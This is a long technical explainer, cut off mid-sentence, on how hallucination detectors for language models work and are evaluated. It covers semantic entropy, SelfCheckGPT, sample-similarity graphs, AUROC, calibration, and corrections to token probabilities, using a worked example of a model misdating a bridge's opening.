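# Comparing hallucination detectors for language models: what they measure, what they need and whether they work on closed models

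## What does a hallucination detector measure, and how is it judged?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They often write fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the document they should be drawing on, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector gives a model's answer a score, which should be higher when the answer is a hallucination. Whoever runs the model can then choose a cut-off and withhold answers that score above it, pass them to a person, or look up the facts before replying.

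Some detectors check the answer against an encyclopedia or a search engine. Others use only what the model produces: its answers when asked the same question several times, the probabilities it assigns to its words, its assessment of its own answer, and its hedging. As an example for all of these, suppose someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened. The figures are invented for illustration.

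| Observation | Value |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | "The bridge opened in 1931" |
| The true year | 1928 |
| Five further answers to the same question | 1931, 1931, 1931, 1928, 1934 |
| Probability of each word as the model wrote it | The 0.6, bridge 0.7, opened 0.5, in 0.9, 1931 0.55 |
| Probability on "True" when someone asks the model whether its answer is true | 0.72 |
| Confidence the model states when someone asks for a number | 90% |

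### False, or merely unsupported

The word "hallucination" has been used both for answers that are false about the world and for answers that lack support in a source the user supplied. An answer can have either fault without the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any passage of a summary that the document does not support, even a true one. As models became more capable, it also came to mean falsehood.

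Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. That reply is a hallucination when judged against the passage but true when judged against the real world. They conclude that calling a reply a hallucination requires specifying which reference decides what is true and a rule for what happens when references conflict.

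*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions for hallucination, describes a case in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is correct but unfaithful to the document. *HalluLens* also proposes measuring hallucination against the model's training data instead of the world. If the training data ended in September 2023 and the model names Tokyo as the latest host, the answer is out of date, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. It is a hallucination under the wider usage, in which any fluent falsehood counts. The bridge answer is a hallucination in this wider sense because it is wrong about the world, and no source document is involved.

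### Confabulations and consistent errors

Wrong answers also tend to vary more than correct ones when somebody repeats the question. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

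Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such answers confabulations, meaning that they are wrong and also arbitrary, because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices). A confabulating model may sometimes answer correctly. In one of their examples, a model named the target of the drug Sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. The term excludes cases where a model is wrong in the same way every time, for instance because its training data repeated a common misconception.

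Those remaining cases are consistent errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes the model's main answer, samples 15 more at random, and counts a consistent error when the main answer is wrong and all 15 share its meaning. A single answer with a different meaning excludes a case, so the definition picks out the extreme end of a scale more than a separate kind of error. The bridge answer is far from that end, since two of only five repeats differ from it.

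Researchers define "confabulation" differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for a confident wrong answer that cannot be corrected by rephrasing the question or changing the instructions or sampling settings. If such a change does produce the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The birthday dates could be confabulations under both this definition and that of Farquhar and colleagues. A misconception that the model repeats every time counts only under Kim and colleagues' definition. The bridge answer changed to 1928 in one repeat, so it is a confabulation only as Farquhar and colleagues define the word, which is how it is used from here on.

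### How a model writes an answer

Confabulation is possible because chance plays a part in the writing. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The program picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

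P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

If each word of the bridge answer is one token, this comes to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.10. Programmers usually store the logarithm of each token probability, called the logprob. Multiplying many probabilities soon gives a number too small to handle, and adding their logprobs instead avoids this problem.

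A program that always picks the most probable token is decoding greedily, and it will give much the same answer each time. A program that picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, is sampling, and each answer it produces is a sample. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how random the choice is. In effect, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to 0.84 and 0.16, and 2 changes them to 0.60 and 0.40. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

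Sampling temperature matters for detection because a low temperature makes any model look consistent. Tan and colleagues drew their 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but an error that is repeated across samples at 0.5 may still vary at 1.

The procedure continues even when the probabilities are thinly spread. Kalai and colleagues attribute the tendency to answer anyway partly to grading. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. Rare facts add to the problem. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they predict that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays just after its first stage of training.

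### Deciding when two answers agree

A detector that compares samples has to recognize when different wordings, such as "It opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931", mean the same thing. The usual tool is an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and reports whether one implies the other, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group only when each implies the other in the context of the question. Context matters because "Paris" implies nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris." They tried both DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model trained specifically for entailment, and general-purpose models prompted to choose one of the three labels. They settled on GPT-3.5, whose labels agreed well with those of human raters.

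The two-way test can separate answers that are compatible. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the test put the samples in separate groups and a correct answer looked unstable. This problem does not arise with the bridge samples, because 1931, 1928 and 1934 contradict one another.

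With samples, token probabilities and entailment in hand, the four signals are quick to state:

- Semantic inconsistency is disagreement in meaning between samples, as when two of the five further bridge answers depart from 1931.
- A corrected probability is a score from the token probabilities, with an adjustment so that length, wording and unimportant words count for less.
- Self-reflection asks the model to judge its own answer, either through the probability it gives to the word "True", known as P(True) and here 0.72, or through a number it states, its verbalized confidence, here 90%.
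- Linguistic markers are words in the answer that signal doubt or certainty, such as "probably" or "definitely", and the bridge answer contains none.

### Uncertainty as a stand-in for error

A detector without reference documents measures the model's uncertainty, either by how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers or by how much doubt its text expresses. Treating uncertainty as a sign of falsehood assumes that models are mostly wrong where they are uncertain. Belikova and Rykov (2026) call agreement between samples "only an indirect proxy for factual support" in *Mycelium*, a review of detectors and their benchmarks.

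Detectors that treat uncertainty as a sign of hallucination can miss hallucinations and flag correct answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) reports hallucinations with high confidence and correct answers with low confidence. According to the paper, whether a hallucination shows uncertainty depends on its cause. Missing knowledge, too much randomness and unfaithful generation often produce uncertainty, but wrong knowledge usually does not, because the model has learned the falsehood as firmly as it learns facts. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that detectors based on token probabilities tend to flag too much.

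Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data or the question. An example of the second kind is a model asked to name a river in France, whose answers will vary from sample to sample but may all be correct. Kang and colleagues also distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. A score for the question, such as one that measures the spread of the samples, is the same whether the model replied 1931 or 1928, so it can indicate that the question is risky but not which year is right.

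How well uncertainty predicts hallucination depends on the kind of hallucination. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and three open models. On short factual questions, all six families of score separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing. On faithfulness to a supplied document, they came much closer to guessing. The models were small and old by 2026 standards (two versions of Llama 2 and one Mistral), so the exact figures may not carry over. The difference between the tasks is more plausible, because a model can be certain of a true statement that the supplied document does not contain.

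### Levels of access

The signals a detector can use depend on its access to the model, which Kang and colleagues divide into three levels. Black-box access gives only the text. Grey-box access adds token probabilities. White-box access adds internal activations, the numbers the model computes between reading the question and producing the next token. In practice, white-box access requires running the model on one's own machines.

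Other papers define these classes differently. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, call a model "black-box" even when its interface returns logprobs. Agnimo and colleagues use only two classes and count token probabilities as white-box. P(True) has been placed in all three classes. Kang and colleagues call it black-box, Agnimo and colleagues call it white-box, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) call it grey-box in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol. Grey-box fits best because the detector needs the probability of a word as well as the word itself. These labels do not show which signals a commercial service actually provides.

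### Scoring the detector: AUROC

To test a detector, researchers collect answers and have a person, a text-matching rule or another model label each one right or wrong, though these labels can be disputed. They then usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct answer.

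AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one hallucination and one correct answer, in which the hallucination gets the higher score. A tie counts as half. Suppose three hallucinations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four correct answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The hallucination at 0.9 scores higher than all four correct answers, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 score higher than three each. The detector therefore ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score correct answers higher than hallucinations.

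AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. This lets researchers compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. However, AUROC does not provide a cut-off or reflect how common hallucinations are. Suppose a cut-off catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector flags 400 hallucinations and 100 correct answers. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 40 hallucinations and 190 correct answers, so more than four in five flags are false alarms. The AUROC can be identical in the two cases. For this reason, Agnimo and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which does depend on the balance of right and wrong answers. Precision is the share of flags that are justified, and recall is the share of errors caught.

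Belikova and Rykov treat an AUROC as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. One choice that can shift it is how the benchmark handles "I don't know". Li and colleagues exclude such replies, while Kim and colleagues examined how seven uncertainty-based detectors score them. The detectors gave their highest mean score, 0.61, to questions that the model never answered correctly but met with open doubt under at least one wording. Confident errors that persisted under every rephrasing averaged 0.54, and those that some rephrasing corrected averaged 0.43. The seven detectors differed considerably from one another, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.25, so these gaps are less certain than the means suggest. But if a test counts open doubt as hallucination, a detector can earn part of its AUROC by finding doubt that any reader of the answer could see. Kim and colleagues also audited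 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. When a model states 90% confidence, nine in ten of those answers should be right. The bridge answer alone cannot show that the model is miscalibrated, because 90% confidence allows for one error in ten. Calibration has to be measured over many answers. If only 70 out of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

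A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated but useless for detecting hallucinations. If the score is 70% for every answer and 70% of the answers are right, calibration is perfect but the AUROC is 0.5, because the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores can also separate them perfectly while being poorly calibrated. If every right answer scores 90% and every wrong one 89%, the AUROC is 1, but the scores are far from the actual probabilities of being right. Li and colleagues write that the reliability of verbalized confidence depends on its calibration, which is true for a user who reads "90%" as a probability and acts on it. A user who only wants to recheck the riskiest tenth of a model's answers just needs the scores to rank them correctly.

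## What does disagreement between repeated answers reveal?

The five additional answers about the bridge gave three different years. A bridge opens once, so at least two of them are wrong, and a program can detect this without being given the correct year. Semantic inconsistency detectors turn this kind of disagreement into a score.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Entropy measures the spread of probability over a set of outcomes. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed computing it over meanings instead of wordings, in four steps:

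1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two imply each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group totals.

In symbols, with ln for the natural logarithm:

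P(group) = sum of P(answer) over the answers in the group

Semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Grouping the first two answers gives totals of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects the low uncertainty about the city.

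An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers get lower probabilities. In the 2024 version of the method, Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which for the bridge answer is 0.64 rather than 0.10. Group totals can then exceed one, so they divide each total by the sum of all the totals. Suppose each of the three 1931 answers has a mean of 0.64, the 1928 answer 0.55 and the 1934 answer 0.45. The totals are 1.92, 0.55 and 0.45, the shares are 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15, and the semantic entropy is about 0.88 nats.

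Farquhar and colleagues also give a discrete version for models that do not reveal token probabilities. It uses the share of samples in each group. The bridge samples form groups of three, one and one, so:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95 nats

Five samples with five different meanings would give the maximum discrete semantic entropy, ln 5 or about 1.61 nats, and five with the same meaning would give zero. Li and colleagues class semantic entropy as grey-box, which fits the version that uses token probabilities, but the discrete version needs only text.

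The discrete score is coarse when samples are few. Five samples can split into groups in only seven ways, giving seven possible scores, so many questions will tie. The score also tends to be too low, because a few samples will miss some less likely meanings. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), which uses semantic entropy on multiple-choice questions, applies the standard Miller–Madow correction. It adds the number of groups minus one, divided by twice the number of samples, which would raise the bridge score by 0.2, to 1.15. More samples also help but require more computation. Some researchers instead estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activations in a single pass.

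### The first tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from 2022, using versions with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which came with a passage containing the answer. They drew ten answers per question and counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer.

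With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, beating entropy over wordings, P(True) and the average word overlap between samples. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.89 groups of answers to questions it got wrong and 1.89 to those it got right. Counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 there, so most of semantic entropy's performance came from the count. On CoQA, the count alone reached only 0.66, and the probabilities contributed much more.

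The 2024 study tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues left out the source passages that accompany some of these questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more, at a temperature of 0.1, as the answer to be tested. GPT-4 then compared that answer with the reference.

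Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one. Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test also counted consistent errors, which the method cannot detect. That is a fair way to judge the method, but 0.790 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to catch wrong answers of every kind.

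Unlike Farquhar and colleagues, Kuhn and colleagues found that the sampling temperature mattered a good deal. A temperature of 0.5 worked best, because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate. The two papers used different models and questions, so neither 0.5 nor the temperature of 1 in Farquhar and colleagues' later paper is a safe default for a new model.

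### Checking a long answer sentence by sentence

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks each sentence of one main answer against the samples. This suits passages with many facts, such as biographies, because two versions rarely mean exactly the same thing and grouping whole passages by meaning would put nearly every sample in its own group. A sentence scores near 0 if the samples support it and near 1 if they do not. The bridge answer is a single sentence that two of the five samples do not support, so it scores 2/5, or 0.4.

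Unlike semantic entropy, the SelfCheckGPT score depends on which answer the user received. If the main answer had been 1928 and the five samples had stayed the same, the semantic entropy would still be 0.95, but the SelfCheckGPT score would rise to 4/5. The true answer would then look twice as risky as the false one, because the samples only show which answer the model gives most often.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with a sample:

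- **BERTScore**, a measure of similarity between texts, finds the closest sentence in each sample. The score is one minus the average similarity.
- **Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A separate model answers them once from the main answer and once from each sample, and the score reflects how often the two choices differ.
- **Word counts** come from the samples and the main answer together. The sentence's score depends on its rarest word, so a name or date that hardly ever recurs makes the sentence suspect.
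- **Entailment** uses a classifier's probability that the sample contradicts the sentence, averaged over the samples. The calculation drops the "neutral" label and rescales the other two to add up to one.
- **Prompting** asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences, rating 39.9% seriously wrong, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. GPT-3 generated the main answer at temperature 0 and the 20 samples per passage at temperature 1. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for finding false sentences and the correlation between a passage's average score and its average human rating.

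| Detector | Area under precision–recall curve (%) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0 | – |
| GPT-3's probability for its least likely token | 87.5 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 0.61 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 0.78 |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because 73% of the sentences were false, so random guessing would score 73. On the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, prompting scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random guessing.

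Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With prompting, the correlation rose only from 0.78 to 0.86, so the samples were a fairly good substitute for a reference text in this test. However, GPT-3 made far more mistakes about these people than current models would.

Prompting takes about 160 calls per passage with 20 samples, because a passage averaged eight sentences and each is checked against every sample. Using four samples lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.76. Counting words takes by far the least compute of the variants. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends it by pooling the counts of words with very similar meanings, so that a synonym no longer makes a sentence look suspect.

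### Splitting biographies into claims

Because one sentence can mix true and false statements, Farquhar and colleagues assess long answers one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and split the text into 150 claims. They judged 45 of the claims false.

For each claim, the researchers had a model write six questions that the claim could answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three times in as few words as possible. Having the model rewrite a sentence several times would not have worked, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. For each question, they computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averaged it over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown"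 or "not available", they set the entropy for that question to its maximum.

This method separated false claims from true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True) based on repeated yes-or-no answers. But when the fifth of claims that each detector scored as most suspect was discarded, the claims left by P(True) were slightly more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues traced most mistakes to the question-writing step, where some questions didn't address the main point of the claim. The test included only 45 false claims from 21 biographies, too few to settle close comparisons. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 18 new answers per claim, or nearly 130 per biography.

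### Comparing answers without fixed groups

Lexical similarity is the simplest alternative. It averages the word overlap between all pairs of samples, usually with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. It needs no entailment model, but word overlap can be a poor guide to whether answers agree. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1928" give different years but score 0.8 because they share four of their five words. "It was inaugurated in 1931" gives the same year as the first sentence but scores only 0.4 against it.

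Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, also compare the meanings of sampled answers, but they score each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 instead of deciding whether the two answers match. The score can be, for example, the entailment model's probability that one answer implies the other, averaged over both directions. They then treat the answers as points in a network, use the scores as the weights of the connections, and summarize the network in several ways.

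The degree of an answer is the sum of its weights, including a weight of 1 with itself. If two bridge answers have a weight of 1 when they give the same year and 0 otherwise, each 1931 answer has a degree of 3, and the other two answers each have a degree of 1. Dividing each degree by the number of samples gives the answer's confidence, which is 0.6 for 1931 and 0.2 for 1928 and 1934. The uncertainty of the question is the average distance between answers, 1 − 11/25 = 0.56.

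A second measure comes from the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how the points connect. In the bridge example, the measure equals 3, the number of groups. When answers match only partly, it can fall between whole numbers. Ten answers to a question about the rock group of Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters scored slightly above 2, while ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier scored almost 6.

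Eccentricity uses the same matrix to give every answer a position, so that similar answers lie close together. An answer far from the centre gets low confidence, and a question gets high uncertainty if its answers lie far from the centre overall. Agnimo and colleagues describe two more related methods. Kernel language entropy computes an entropy from the network's eigenvalues, and LUQ, designed for long texts, averages the entailment probabilities over pairs.

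Lin and colleagues drew 20 answers per question and measured how accuracy improves as a user rejects more of the riskiest answers. On TriviaQA with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the average accuracy over all rejection levels was 61.2% for random rejection and 87.0% for perfect rejection. The three network measures reached between 84.7% and 85.3%, lexical similarity 80.3% and semantic entropy 79.2%. With Llama 2, semantic entropy was slightly ahead of the network measures, at 94.0% against about 93.1%, so the advantage depended on the model. Lexical similarity may have beaten semantic entropy on LLaMA because short trivia answers leave little room for paraphrase.

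The method of comparing two answers mattered more than the method of summarizing the network. Checking whether answers entailed each other worked better than checking that they didn't contradict each other, and one example shows why. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers such as "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Such answers rarely contradict one another, so measuring contradiction indicated little uncertainty. But they do not imply one another either, so measuring entailment can reveal the uncertainty.

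### Questions with several right answers

Repeated answers can disagree because a question has more than one defensible answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking in which year the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. The problem is worse for open requests, such as the earlier one to name a river in France. A model that spreads its probability evenly over five French rivers has a semantic entropy of 1.61 nats, the same as a model that spreads it evenly over five wrong years.

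*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures this problem with 539 sets of three matched questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several. The third leaves out so much context that the only proper response is to ask what the user means. The test covered 16 detectors on five models, including GPT-4.1. The table gives average scores, where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting every wrong answer before any right one.

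| Detector | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Eigenvalue measure | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Degree | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Eccentricity | 0.553 | 0.415 | 0.397 |
| Number of groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |

The two declines have opposite causes. When a question had several right answers, correct replies received higher scores, which caused false alarms. When a question was unclear, the models almost never responded with a clarifying question. They repeatedly answered the same interpretation, so their samples agreed and the detectors missed the problem.

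When several answers were right, some detectors did slightly better on two of the smaller models, but detection got worse overall. A limited check on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only detectors that need no token probabilities, found the same overall decline. Trivia questions with one accepted answer, which the early tests mainly used, are therefore close to the best case for these detectors. When users ask for examples, suggestions or opinions, disagreement is a much weaker sign of error.

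### Mistakes in grouping

Even when a question has one answer, the entailment model can separate samples that agree. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. But a single mistake has a large effect when there are few samples. If five answers all mean the same thing and the model wrongly splits one off, the discrete semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.50 nats, over half the score of the bridge question.

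The chance of a false split also grows with the number of comparisons. Grouping ten answers with the same meaning requires nine comparisons. If each had an independent 7.3% chance of error, about half of the questions with ten such answers would have at least one false split. Real errors probably cluster on awkward wordings, so the true share should be lower, but false splits are probably not rare.

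A looser rule carries the opposite risk of grouping answers that disagree. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues put two answers together if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This would have joined "1998" and "1 October 1998" in their BSkyB example. Another question from Lin and colleagues is about the city whose patron god was Zeus. Suppose the samples are "Greece", "Olympia" and "Corinth", in that order. Olympia and Corinth each imply Greece, so a program that compares new answers only with the first member of a group would put all three together, although Olympia and Corinth are rival answers. If "Olympia" came first, "Corinth" would start its own group, so the score would depend on the order of the samples.

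Several newer detectors avoid fixed groups for this reason. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) lists three. Kernel language entropy uses graded similarity, semantic nearest neighbour entropy directly combines the similarities between pairs of answers, and semantic density weights distances in meaning by the probabilities of the answers. The paper notes that all three remain sensitive to the choice of similarity function.

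Semantic density, which uses a finer measure of similarity between answers, had the highest score (0.644) of the 16 detectors in *Why Don't You Know?* on questions with one right answer. On questions with several right answers, its score dropped to 0.392, below plain semantic entropy. A finer measure cannot help when the answers differ and are all correct.

Vipulanandan and colleagues address a different weakness, the instability of the sequence probabilities. They estimate how much a small disturbance would change each probability, and shift the unstable ones towards greater uncertainty before computing the entropy. Across 116 experiments on models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, they report consistently higher AUROC than earlier detectors. However, their method still sorts answers with two-way entailment, so it makes the same grouping mistakes. These mistakes don't arise with multiple-choice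 questions, for which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* groups answers by the letter they choose.

### Samples that barely vary

All of these detectors stop working at a temperature of zero, as Lin and colleagues point out. Even at higher temperatures, a model may give answers that all mean the same thing, and semantic entropy is then zero whether those answers are right or wrong.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) separately examines questions for which all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers fell into one group. Of these answers, 44% were wrong on one question set and 25% on the other, TriviaQA. Semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.5 on both. The paper's proposed replacement uses the raw scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.67 on the first set and 0.62 on TriviaQA. These results are only modestly better than chance, and the method requires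 access to the raw scores.

Common misconceptions often lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, with five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. Average entropy was close to zero for both wrong answers (0.115) and right ones (0.060), and semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.58. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same task.

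Another approach is to encourage more varied answers. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) steers sampling towards answers that differ in meaning, and reports better results than earlier detectors on several question-answering tasks. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, change the prompt instead, which requires only one extra answer. They ask the question again with the reply already begun as "I am not sure but it could be", and check whether the answer matches the model's ordinary one.

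In their test on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, 88% of true answers stayed the same after the change, but so did 45% of false ones. A detector that flags every changed answer would have an AUROC of about 0.71. Beginning the reply with "It must be" worked at least as well. With that opening, 83% of true answers and 33% of false ones stayed the same, for an AUROC of about 0.75. The method seems to work because the opening disturbs the model's answer, not because it expresses doubt. The test used text-davinci-003, which is long out of date, and newer models may react differently to such openings.

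With very small models, repeated answers can even disagree more when the model is correct than when it hallucinates. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested detectors on 600 answers from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with five samples per question, and semantic entropy tended to show this reversal. A simpler measure, the overlap between the claims in different samples, did not reverse, but its AUROC was only 0.638. The share of hallucinations differed by a factor of 37 between the three subject areas, so some of the reversal may come from pooling unlike questions. Anyone who plans to use semantic entropy on a model of this size should first check, on answers already known to be right or wrong, that high scores go with errors.

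## How can token probabilities be corrected to show doubt about facts?

Using token probabilities takes less computation than comparing samples because it requires only one answer to each question instead of several. Multiplying an answer's token probabilities gives its sequence probability, which is 0.104 for the bridge answer. The simplest detector based on token probabilities flags answers with a low sequence probability.

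The sequence probability of 0.104 is far too low as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, since the model gave the year 1931 a probability of 0.55. It is low partly because of the answer's length. If the model had replied with only "1931", at the same 0.55, the sequence probability would have been more than five times as high, even though the model would have been just as uncertain about the year.

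The product also mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. The model gave "opened" a probability of only 0.5, perhaps because "was inaugurated" would have worked as well. "Opened" accounts for 31% of the total logprob and "The" for 23%, while "1931", the only wrong word, accounts for 26%. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. When a user asks for an opinion, a model can spread its token probabilities over many phrasings of the same view.

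### Correcting for length

The usual first correction raises each token's probability to the power 1/L, where L is the number of tokens in the answer:

Length-normalized probability = P(token 1)^(1/L) × P(token 2)^(1/L) × …

This is the geometric mean that Farquhar and colleagues use in semantic entropy. For the bridge answer, it is 0.636. Perplexity is its reciprocal, here 1.57, so the two rank answers identically. In *MARS*, Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) credit the correction to Malinin and Gales, who wanted to compare short and long outputs more fairly.

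Averaging can hide doubt about one fact when the other words are easy to predict. Suppose a 20-word answer contains nineteen words with a probability of 0.95 and a year with a probability of 0.2. Its length-normalized probability is 0.88, much higher than the bridge answer's, although the year is close to a guess. *CoT-UQ* (2025) includes the lowest token probability among its baselines. This score avoids the problem with averaging, but in the bridge answer the lowest probability is 0.5, for "opened" and not for the year.

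Length normalization does not always improve detection. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested four chat models of 13 to 33 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, averaging each score over five samples. The raw sequence probability had a mean AUROC of 0.675, and the length-normalized version had 0.644. The labels may explain part of this difference, because they counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference exceeded a threshold, and this rule can mark long answers wrong for being long. The raw probability would then benefit because it also falls with length.

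### Giving important words more weight

Neither score distinguishes "1931" from "The". Duan and colleagues proposed TokenSAR, which weights each token by its relevance to the meaning. A program deletes one token at a time and uses a sentence-similarity model to compare the shortened text with the original. Relevance is one minus the similarity, so a token that changes the meaning a lot gets a high value. The program then rescales the relevances to add up to one and computes:

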